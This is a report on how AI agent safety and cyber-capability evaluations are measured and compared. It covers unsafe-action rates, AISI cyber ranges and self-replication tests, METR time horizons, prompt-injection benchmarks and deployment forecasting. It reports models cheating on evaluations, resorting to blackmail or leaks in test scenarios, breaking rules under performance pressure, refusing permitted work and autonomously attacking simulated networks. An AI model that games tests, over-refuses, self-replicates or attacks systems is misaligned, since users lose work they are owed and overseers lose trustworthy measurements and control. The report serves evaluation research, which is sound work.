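*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 356 tasks with real browsers, files and messaging tools in a sandbox. Agents often had to log in, find a page or download a file before they faced a risky choice, and between 35% and 49% of runs failed before that point. The reported unsafe rates exclude these runs. The last column below includes them by multiplying the unsafe rate by the share of runs that reached the risky point.

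| Model | Failed before the risky point | Unsafe, among runs that reached it | Unsafe, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% | 49% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40% | 51% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 35% | 53% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46% | 62% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49% | 63% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 66% | 36% |
| o3-mini | 43% | 73% | 41% |

GPT-5 was safer than both DeepSeek models when it reached a risky choice, but it looks slightly worse across all runs because it reached such choices more often. If a new version of DeepSeek-R1 never got stuck on a login page but was otherwise unchanged, its unsafe rate across all runs could nearly double, from 32% to 63%, without the model behaving any less safely when it faced a risky choice. This assumes that the tasks it currently fails are as risky as the others, which nobody can know until an agent gets through them.

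The automatic grader also has difficulty telling failure from safety. When two experts reviewed a sample of GPT-4o's runs, they classed 21% as early failures and 72% as unsafe. The grader classed 42% of the same runs as early failures and 36% as unsafe. It often treated a login problem or a tool error as the end of the task, although the agent had recovered and then done something unsafe. By the experts' count, GPT-4o was unsafe in 90% of the runs that reached a risky point. If the grader makes this mistake more often for some models than for others, the ranking in the table could be wrong too.

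The results also depended heavily on the user's intent. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was unsafe in 30% of runs where the user had a malicious aim, the lowest rate of any model, but in 86% of runs where the request was harmless and the danger lay in how the agent carried it out. In one task with a harmless request, GPT-4o wrote a secret access key directly into a program's code. Testing only refusals would have ranked Claude Sonnet 3.7 first and missed its main weakness.

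In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, safer models generally made progress on more tasks, so the safest models' low unsafe rates did not come from doing very little. Across 12 models, the rank correlation between the unsafe rate and the share of tasks at least partly completed was −0.85. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unsafe in 0.9% of episodes and made progress in 54%, while Llama-3.3-70B was unsafe in 93% and made progress in 17%. The test design may explain some of this correlation, because the legitimate task was often to prepare a recommendation and wait for approval. An agent that acted without approval had arguably not done what the user asked.

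Some models were still overly cautious. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or stopped in 26% of episodes when it could have continued safely, compared with 9% for GLM-5.1. GLM-5.1 completed more of the work but was unsafe in 16% of episodes, compared with 4% for Haiku.

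## Cyber capability, from single tasks to simulated networks

A model that agrees to a harmful request can do little damage if it lacks the skill to carry it out. Developers and government institutes therefore also test what a model could do if it tried. These tests count as safety evaluations because the results help developers decide which safeguards a model needs and who may use it. Testers often switch off the model's safeguards first to learn what it could do if somebody got around them. A high score means the model could do more harm, and a low score is reassuring only if the model had enough time and computing power to succeed.

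A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. Nobody can test this on working banks and power grids, so OpenAI has to extrapolate from simulations. GPT-6 Astra did well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the threshold.

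### Trends on separate tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built harder cyber tests as models have improved. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes moving from questions in a chat window to "capture the flag" challenges, and then to simulated attacks with many steps. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find a weakness in a target system and retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed them in 73% of attempts.

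AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* derives a trend from results on a set of such tasks. AISI assigns each task the time a human expert would need, which it measured for over a third of the tasks and estimated for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the length by 8 and the faster one by about 34. Two newer models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend implied.

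In the little over six months between Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, 16 minutes would have grown to about 28 minutes at the slower rate or 41 at the faster one. But Mythos Preview completed every task of eight hours or more in the set, in every run. The comparison is rough because it starts from a single model, Sonnet 4.5, while AISI fitted its curve to several.

AISI checked whether the 4.7-month estimate depended on any single model by leaving out one model at a time, which gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This was good evidence that the curve fitted past models, but it could not show that the next two models would depart from it. AISI does not treat the curve as a forecast and says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

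The tasks also became too easy to measure the newest models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 always solved five of those six, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, it always solved the sixth too, and success rates became so high that AISI could not calculate a task length. The limit keeps models comparable but understates what they can do. AISI has found that raising token limits changes how fast the best models appear to improve, so a doubling time applies only to the token budget that testers used.

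### METR's 16-hour limit

The non-profit METR introduced this kind of measurement, mainly for software tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the 50% *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent would complete half the time. It is not the length of time an agent can work alone. METR finds it by fitting a logistic curve, which can be written as

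logit P(success) = β · log₂(h/t)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the time horizon, and β describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In that range, a small change in the success rate on long tasks can greatly change the estimate. If a model completes 95% of 8-hour tasks and 90% of 16-hour tasks, extending the curve of success rate against task length to 50% gives a horizon of about 123 hours, far longer than any task in the test. If the model completes 88% of the 16-hour tasks instead, the horizon falls to about 68 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, only 31 took eight hours or more, so a single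 task can change the success rate on long tasks by about 3 percentage points.

Errors in the human times make this worse. METR (2026) estimated that correcting them might reduce the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. METR (2026) also found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating attempts, which were more frequent than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

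METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update estimates that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but if they are right, rapid growth continued past the old limit.

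AI gains did not continue in the same way on every kind of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker where success requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Even among tasks with clear answers, time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software (METR, 2026).

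Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because software can score them, and that extending METR's chart therefore overstates what models can do in messy real work. This is a good reason not to apply METR's time horizon to ordinary jobs, but it is less reassuring about cyberattacks, where success is often easy to check.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

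Even expert-level challenges test skills separately, while a real attack requires dozens of steps that depend on one another. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, writes in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put tasks in order, follow a branching plan or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that tests of separate tasks underestimate operational risk, though these failures would make such tests overestimate what a model can accomplish.

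To measure a complete operation, AISI built a *cyber range*, a simulated network on which it can test attacks safely. The range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. An early version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished in 6 of 10. It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version could not finish that range.

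The difference between 3 and 6 out of 10 on The Last Ones could easily be luck, since two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The later version's success on Cooling Tower is additional evidence of a real improvement.

As a simple baseline for interpreting these results, suppose an agent has the same independent chance of success at every step and its first failure ends the run.

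| Success per step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

Finishing 3 runs in 10 would require 96.3% success per step, and finishing 6 in 10 would require 98.4%. The number of complete attacks would double if the chance of failing a step fell only from 3.7% to 1.6%.

The same improvement can therefore look very different depending on whether it is measured by partial progress or complete success. When success per step rises from 95% to 98%, the average number of steps completed rises by about half, but the chance of finishing nearly triples. Average steps are more useful for early warning because they can rise even when no model finishes. The completion rate better indicates whether an attacker would reach the final goal, though an attack that stops at step 20 could still do serious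 harm.

AISI's results also differ from the baseline. If the three complete runs of the early Mythos Preview each covered 32 steps and the overall average was 22, the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18. That is only slightly above Opus 4.6's average of 16, so most of the newer model's lead came from the runs it finished. If the risk of failure were the same at every step, the failed runs should have ended after about 13 steps on average. Later steps may have been harder, but ten runs are too few to be sure.

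Success on separate tasks predicted these results poorly. If Mythos Preview's 73% success rate on expert challenges had applied to every step, it would have finished about once in 24,000 attempts. For GPT-5.5, success on separate tasks suggested too high a completion rate. It solved nearly every separate task of 8 to 12 hours but finished the 20-hour range in only 3 of 10 attempts, despite having a much larger token budget there.

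The 73% calculation fails partly because many steps are probably easier than an expert challenge, and partly because an agent can retry a step. If each try succeeds half the time and the agent gets five tries per step, it passes each step 96.9% of the time and finishes all 32 steps 36% of the time. Running out of tokens may then matter more than making a mistake, which is consistent with AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was still making progress as its budget approached 100 million tokens.

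### Adding defences

The agent could retry because nobody was trying to stop it. AISI says its ranges "lack security features that are often present, such as active defenders and defensive tooling" and have "no penalties for the model for undertaking actions that would trigger security alerts". The agent also starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, but did not conclude that it could attack well-defended ones.

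If an alert reduced the agent in the last example from five tries per step to two, its chance of finishing would fall from 36% to about one in 10,000. Real defenders might react differently, but the example shows how much a defence can lower an agent's chance of finishing by limiting retries. A trend measured on undefended networks would not include this effect.

AISI expected ranges without defences to become too easy to distinguish between the best models, so it built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for the hardest, Zero Energy, which is another simulated company network. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately include a route to the goal. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in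 all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

AISI had wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute had already raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, as cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports, but progress was still faster than it predicted.

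The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was hard to predict from tests of separate skills. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, average success rose from 94% to 100% on individual network-attack tasks and from 85% to 100% on tasks that involve finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The older model's scores were already so high that they left little room for improvement. But on Zero Energy, the completion rate went from zero to 100%, with no intermediate results to fit a trend to.

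The range also had a ceiling effect immediately, because both Astra models completed every uninterrupted run, but they still differed in time and cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Testers who record such measures from the start can keep comparing models after the success rate stops being useful.

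Zero Energy is still easier than many real networks in important ways. It had automated protection on its computers but no security team, and AISI had to turn off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, so the test hardly measured whether they could get in from outside.

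AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is a reasonable description of the models' skill, since better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. But the models could succeed less often against a defended company, where a security team might stop them.

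Avoiding detection may be the most important skill there, and Irregular found almost no improvement in it. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily conflict with AISI's result, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the two organisations tested different systems.

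The UK's National Cyber Security Centre draws a similarly limited conclusion. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said Zero Energy did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without help. This is a weaker claim than a 100% success rate, and it is more plausible because many companies have poorer security than the simulation.

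In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that useful assessments will probably need people who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests cost more, and the results depend on how skilled the defenders are. Testers could use that skill as a measure of difficulty by running the same network with no defenders, then with automated responses, and then with increasingly experienced human teams. In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI also plans to start some runs outside the network and others inside it. If a model succeeded from inside but not from outside, testers would know that getting into the network was the step that limited it.

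### Self-replication

AISI also tests abilities that an AI system would need to copy itself to computers outside its developer's control. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success on these component tasks rose from under 5% to over 60%, but AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in the real world.

These two findings are compatible because models with the same average success on the components can differ widely in how often they complete the whole operation. Suppose copying requires five components and a model's average success on them is 60%. If it always succeeds at three and never at the other two, it never completes the operation. If it has an independent 60% chance at each, it completes all five about 8% of the time. If 60% of runs succeed at every component and the rest fail at every component, it completes the operation 60% of the time.

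Extrapolating from the components therefore requires the result for each one, especially the weakest, and some complete attempts in a simulation. A model that gains its one missing ability could abruptly go from never succeeding to succeeding often, even though its average across the components rises only modestly. AISI published its judgment in December 2025, before any model had finished The Last Ones, so it may not hold for the models that solved Zero Energy a year later.

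## Model rankings across several safety benchmarks

AISI could follow one kind of risk through a series of increasingly difficult tests. Developers without such a series often compare models on several published *benchmark suites*, which are sets of test tasks with a common scoring method. Even if every suite ranked the models in the same order, that order might not hold in environments harder than any of them.

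### Twelve models on four suites

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports how 12 models ranked on four suites:

- AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks (50 per model)
- AgentDojo, which tests resistance to prompt injection (50 attacks in each of up to five simulated workspaces)
- InjecAgent, another test of prompt injection (50 attacks)
- ODCV-Bench, which puts agents under pressure to meet a performance target by breaking ethical, legal or safety rules (40 scenarios in two versions each).

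The table shows the published unsafe scores as percentages. Llama 4 Maverick has no AgentHarm score because of limits on access to the model.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4 | 50 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6 | 55 | 0 | 33 |
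| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 50 | 0 | 39 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 12 | 89 | 0 | 35 |
| GLM-5.1 | 12 | 97 | 0 | 25 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 16 | 76 | 0 | 36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 | 97 | 0 | 30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92 | 42 | 16 |

Some models rank at or near the top on one benchmark and last on another. Grok 4.20 has the worst scores on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the best on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 has the best score on ODCV-Bench but ties for the worst on AgentDojo. Llama 4 Maverick is by far the most vulnerable model on InjecAgent but the second safest on ODCV-Bench.

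Many of the smaller differences in rank could be noise. On AgentHarm, all the models except Grok score between 4% and 20%, and even the 95% intervals for the lowest and highest of these scores overlap (1% to 13% for GPT-5.4 and 11% to 33% for Kimi K2.5). On InjecAgent, ten of the 12 models scored zero, and Grok's 2% is a single successful attack. The researchers had already chosen the stronger attack setting because the basic one gave most models a score near zero. Because of this floor effect, InjecAgent results can't show whether those ten models would keep their order on another suite.

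### Kendall's W

To summarise agreement across all four suites, the study uses Kendall's W, which measures how far several rankings agree. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) gives the formula as

W = 12 · Σ (R_i − R̄)² / (m² · (n³ − n))

Here *m* is the number of suites, *n* is the number of models, *R_i* is the sum of model *i*'s ranks, and *R̄* is the average of those sums. Suppose four suites rank three models. If they all agree, the rank sums are 4, 8 and 12, and W is 1. If two suites rank the models in one order and the other two in the opposite order, every model's rank sum is 8 and W is 0.

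A W of 0 therefore means that the rankings cancel out exactly, which unrelated rankings seldom do. Unrelated rankings have an average W of 1/*m*, or 0.25 for four suites. Without ties, W also gives the average rank correlation between pairs of suites:

average correlation = (m · W − 1) / (m − 1)

The study reports a W of 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results, equivalent to an average correlation of about −0.2. The lowest possible average for four rankings is −0.33. The suites' rankings therefore agreed slightly less than unrelated rankings would on average, but not by enough to suggest real opposition. The p-value of 0.94 means that unrelated rankings would produce a W of at least 0.10 about 94% of the time.

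The result doesn't prove that the rankings are unrelated. With 11 models and four suites, W must reach about 0.46, an average correlation of 0.28, to be statistically significant at the 5% level. *DISCERN* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific work, warns that ties, rare events and measurement noise can lower W. Ten models tie on InjecAgent. After the standard correction for ties, the rounded published scores give a W of 0.19, still below 0.25.

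Model rankings were much more similar across AgentDojo's own workspaces. Its banking, Slack, travel and office workspaces had pairwise correlations of 0.76 to 0.92 on Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models. A tau of 0.76 means that about 88% of the pairs are in the same order in both workspaces. The fifth workspace correlated at only about 0.38 with the others, but just five models completed it.

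These four workspaces share their software, scoring and type of attack. They differ in subject, and the researchers did not arrange them by difficulty. Their agreement supports a prediction about the same attack in, say, a simulated insurance office, but it is weak evidence about a more skilful attack in any of them.

### AgentDojo's scores may be reversed

Most of the disagreement between suites comes from AgentDojo. The published scores give a rank correlation of about +0.3 between AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, but AgentDojo's correlations with them are about −0.3 and −0.6. There is reason to suspect that the AgentDojo column shows the share of attacks that failed rather than succeeded.

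The study ran AgentDojo with Inspect, a testing framework. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* page gives results for two older models under the framework's default attack, which succeeded 8.5% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31.4% against GPT-4o. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested seven models, most of them newer, and found that fixed-target attacks on AgentDojo succeeded at most 2.2% of the time on the first attempt. It would therefore be surprising if nearly every attack worked on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

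The documentation also makes such a mistake easy, because it defines the "security" score as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, then calls the same score the attack success rate. The study calculated its unsafe score as one minus security. If the software had recorded successful attacks under "security", the study would have counted failed attacks as unsafe and successful ones as safe.

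The researchers concluded that the 100% scores were not a measurement problem. They argue that very capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones, and cite the agreement between workspaces as confirmation. But if the scores were reversed in every workspace, the correlations between workspaces would be the same.

Llama 4 Maverick's results fit the suspected reversal poorly. If the scores were reversed, its unsafe score on AgentDojo would be only 8%, even though 42% of the attacks on InjecAgent succeeded against it. The original run records would show whether the scores were reversed.

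If the column is reversed, the corrected W rises to about 0.56, which is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.01). Among the 11 models with complete results, Grok would then rank last on all four suites, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 would rank near the top on all four. But much of this agreement would depend on Grok. Without it, the average correlation among the three suites that still separate the models would be only about 0.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro would still be inconsistent, with a low score on AgentHarm and the second-highest on ODCV-Bench.

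### Different risks or different difficulty?

The study describes the published scores as contradictory safety conclusions, but also as consistent with four independent dimensions of safety. If the scores are right, the second reading is more plausible. AgentHarm tests whether a model refuses harmful requests from its user, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it ignores text planted by a third party, and ODCV-Bench tests whether it follows the rules when breaking them would improve its results. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another without any of the tests being wrong.

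None of the suites is a harder version of another, either, so W doesn't measure whether safety rankings stay consistent as tasks get harder. AgentDojo and InjecAgent come closest to testing the same risk twice, but the floor effect on InjecAgent rules out a useful comparison.

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence in *Safety, or Just Capability?* They compared 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of agents' runs. InjecAgent had no floor effect here, because the models resisted between 31% and 94% of its attacks. The rank correlations between suites were still weak, at +0.30 for R-Judge and InjecAgent, +0.02 for R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 for InjecAgent and AgentHarm. The model ranking within each suite barely changed when the researchers resampled its items, so having too few items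 probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

Agreement was much stronger when two tests measured nearly the same risk. After an adjustment for general knowledge, AgentHarm had a rank correlation of 0.72 with a separate set of harmful chat requests in disguised wording. This is encouraging for extrapolation, since one test uses chat and the other uses agents with tools. However, the estimate is imprecise (interval 0.17 to 0.97) and concerns only the ranking. A model's unsafe rate can still change greatly, as it did when GPT-4o's rose from 12% to 74% in a browser.

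Wang and colleagues also show that correlations based on a few models can easily mislead. Across their first seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm scores had a correlation of −0.64, which would suggest that models better at recognising safe behaviour were more willing to do harm. Across all 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, either positive or negative.

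### Do realistic environments show higher unsafe rates?

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis* also claims that more realistic suites consistently produce higher unsafe rates than less realistic ones that test similar risks. If this were true, developers could treat unsafe rates from artificial tests as underestimates and adjust them upwards.

The main example compares OpenAgentSafety, which uses real tools in isolated containers, with ToolEmu, in which a language model imitates the tools' responses. Their failure rates aren't comparable. On OpenAgentSafety, agents were unsafe in 50% to 86% of cases with harmless requests, depending on the model, whereas ToolEmu's 23.9% is the failure rate of only the safest agent tested. The tasks and models also differ, and OpenAgentSafety's rates exclude runs that failed early.

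Agent-SafetyBench, another suite in the same survey, is evidence against the claim. It uses simulated environments, and the 16 agents tested behaved safely only 30.4% of the time on average. That implies an unsafe rate of about 70%, in the middle of OpenAgentSafety's range. This comparison shows that the pattern isn't consistent, but it has the same weaknesses as the first, so it doesn't show that fidelity has no effect.

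A more realistic test environment could plausibly raise or lower the failure rate. Real tools may allow harms that an emulator would not reproduce, but they can also be harder to use, so an agent gets stuck before it can do damage. Emulators also cause false alarms. When people reviewed the failures ToolEmu had identified, they rejected 31.2% as unrealistic.

Researchers could measure the effect directly by running the same models on the same tasks, with the same scoring, first in an emulator and then in a container. According to the survey, an emulated test takes about 15 minutes and a real sandbox about 8 hours, so 20 matched pairs would take roughly 165 hours, which is still much less work than rebuilding a whole suite.

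### Safety scores that follow capability

Agreement between suites can also be misleading when both are correlated with general capability. If two suites each have a correlation of 0.8 with capability and otherwise have nothing in common, their correlation with each other will be about 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8). That agreement is not evidence that either suite measures safety.

*Safetywashing* (2024) combined models' results on ordinary capability tests into a single score and compared that score with their results on safety benchmarks. Results on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability or the amount of computing power used in training. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

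Scores on tests of truthfulness, alignment and resistance to fixed attacks correlated strongly with capability, while scores on tests of bias, calibration and resistance to adaptive attacks correlated fairly weakly. The correlation was negative for sycophancy and the risk of helping to make weapons, meaning that more capable models tended to do worse.

Later results suggest that the relationship also depends on the scoring and on the choice of models. Wang and colleagues, who measured general knowledge with MMLU and GPQA, found that R-Judge had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU when scored by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe runs. When the score counted only safe runs, the correlation was 0.16. With only the first nine models, the correlation for safe runs had been 0.85, so someone who stopped there would have dismissed that score as merely measuring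 capability.

Another test covered whether models would resort to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios. In the original group of 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones tended to do so more often, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety. In an enlarged group of 40, the correlation was only −0.16, although the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

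Models with similar knowledge can differ greatly in their vulnerability to prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which people tried to hijack agents. Attacks succeeded in 8.5% of chats with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of chats with Kimi K2, though both models score around 85% on GPQA. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.5%.

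A safety score that correlates with capability may still help predict results on harder tests, but that correlation can change as models improve. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that, in one category of attacks, 30.9% succeeded against the open-weight model OSS-120B, compared with 58% to 59% against GPT-5.4. The researchers attribute the lower rate to OSS-120B's limited context, which caused it to miss the injected text. A version with a longer context could do better on every capability test and also be vulnerable to more attacks.

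### Choosing a set of suites

The survey recommends that developers settle on a common set of 8 to 10 suites that together cover every category of risk. This would make it easier to compare models and notice neglected risks. Extrapolation would also require testing the same models on the same risk at several levels of difficulty.

*On Task, Off Track* comes closer to this design than the four-suite study. It tested seven models on two suites, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, with more than one kind of prompt injection. The near-target attacks below aim for a wrong result close to what the user asked for. The figures are success rates on the first attempt.

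| Model | AgentDojo, fixed target | AgentDojo, near target | AgentDyn, near target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 6.2% | 14.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 1.6% | 9.6% | 15.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7% | 13.1% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 13.7% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% | 16.4% | 17.0% |

The fixed-target results would have poorly predicted the rates under near-target attacks. Fixed-target attacks succeed 0.7% of the time on both GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5, but near-target attacks succeed nearly four times as often on GLM-5.3 as on Claude Opus 5. The ranking under near-target attacks was fairly similar in the second suite, with a rank correlation of 0.79. When the near target was a harmful result instead of just a wrong one, the correlation was only about 0.5. Seven models are too few for precise estimates.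 Even with 18 models, Wang and colleagues could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more.

Each suite also has to be able to separate the models. A short trial can reveal a floor effect like InjecAgent's before testers pay for a full run. They should also check what score a useless strategy would get. On R-Judge's main measure, a model that called every run unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models Wang and colleagues tested.

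To distinguish safety from inability, *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) calculates how often attacks succeed in runs where the agent completed its original task. The rate was 24.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36.7% for GPT-5.4, each in its developer's scaffold. Singapore AISI (2026), which ran shared scenarios with its Korean counterpart, found that agents often completed a task but acted unsafely, looking at data they didn't need or sending information to the wrong people.

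Finally, testers should keep scores for different risks separate, because an average can hide differences that matter to users. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Kimi K2.5 at refusing harmful tasks on AgentHarm (an unsafe score of 6% against 20%), but worse under pressure to meet a target on ODCV-Bench (45% against 30%). Averaging the two benchmarks gives them almost the same score, 25.5% for Gemini and 25% for Kimi. A company whose agent works towards sales targets for trusted staff would care more about the difference on ODCV-Bench.

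## Forecasting behaviour in deployment from tests before release

Benchmark scores can also mislead a developer about how often a failure will happen in use, because a suite doesn't contain requests in the proportions that users send them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* suggests multiplying a model's failure rate on one kind of request by the share of real requests that are of that kind. Its example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an older model that failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful or toxic ones. In WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, about 5 in 10,000 requests concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 were hateful or toxic. The expected frequencies are

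- self-harm: 0.022 × 0.0005 = 1.1 failures per 100,000 requests
- hate and toxicity: 0.049 × 0.0014 = 6.9 failures per 100,000 requests.

In the test, the model failed about twice as often on hateful requests as on self-harm requests, but six times as often after weighting.

This calculation assumes that the test requests are as difficult as the real ones, but test designers often pick difficult ones on purpose. OpenAI tests its models on "challenging prompts", which are real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the prompts about graphic violence and 6.7% of the prompts about sexual content. In ordinary ChatGPT use, however, it produced disallowed violent content 14 times per 100,000 replies and disallowed sexual content about 110 times.

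### Replaying real conversations

Both problems shrink if the test consists of an ordinary sample of real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this approach at OpenAI. It works as follows:

1. Sample recent conversations with the current model at random, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
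2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for an automatic grader, and use it to count each kind of misbehaviour. The resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

For example, if a user asks for a recipe and then for its calories, the new model receives both requests and the old model's recipe, and writes only the reply about the calories. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

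The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 20 categories they tracked, 11 were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about a tool's results. The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, API use and chats with attached files. The results may not hold for those uses or for another company's users.

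The main test was on GPT-5.4. The researchers registered forecasts before its release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April 2026. The main results use the new forecasts, which they registered after the release but a day before they looked at the outcomes. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they ran the simulation retrospectively.

### Direction of change

The simulation was good at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts. Across all tracked categories with changes that large, it was right 84% of the time.

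Part of the simulation's lead over the challenging prompts comes from a floor effect. No model failed on any of the challenging prompts about extremism, so the prediction based on them was no change, which counted as wrong for all three releases. Excluding extremism, the simulation got 9 out of 10 predictions right and the challenging prompts got 7 out of 10. When the real change was less than a factor of 1.5, neither method did much better than guessing (8 and 9 correct out of 14).

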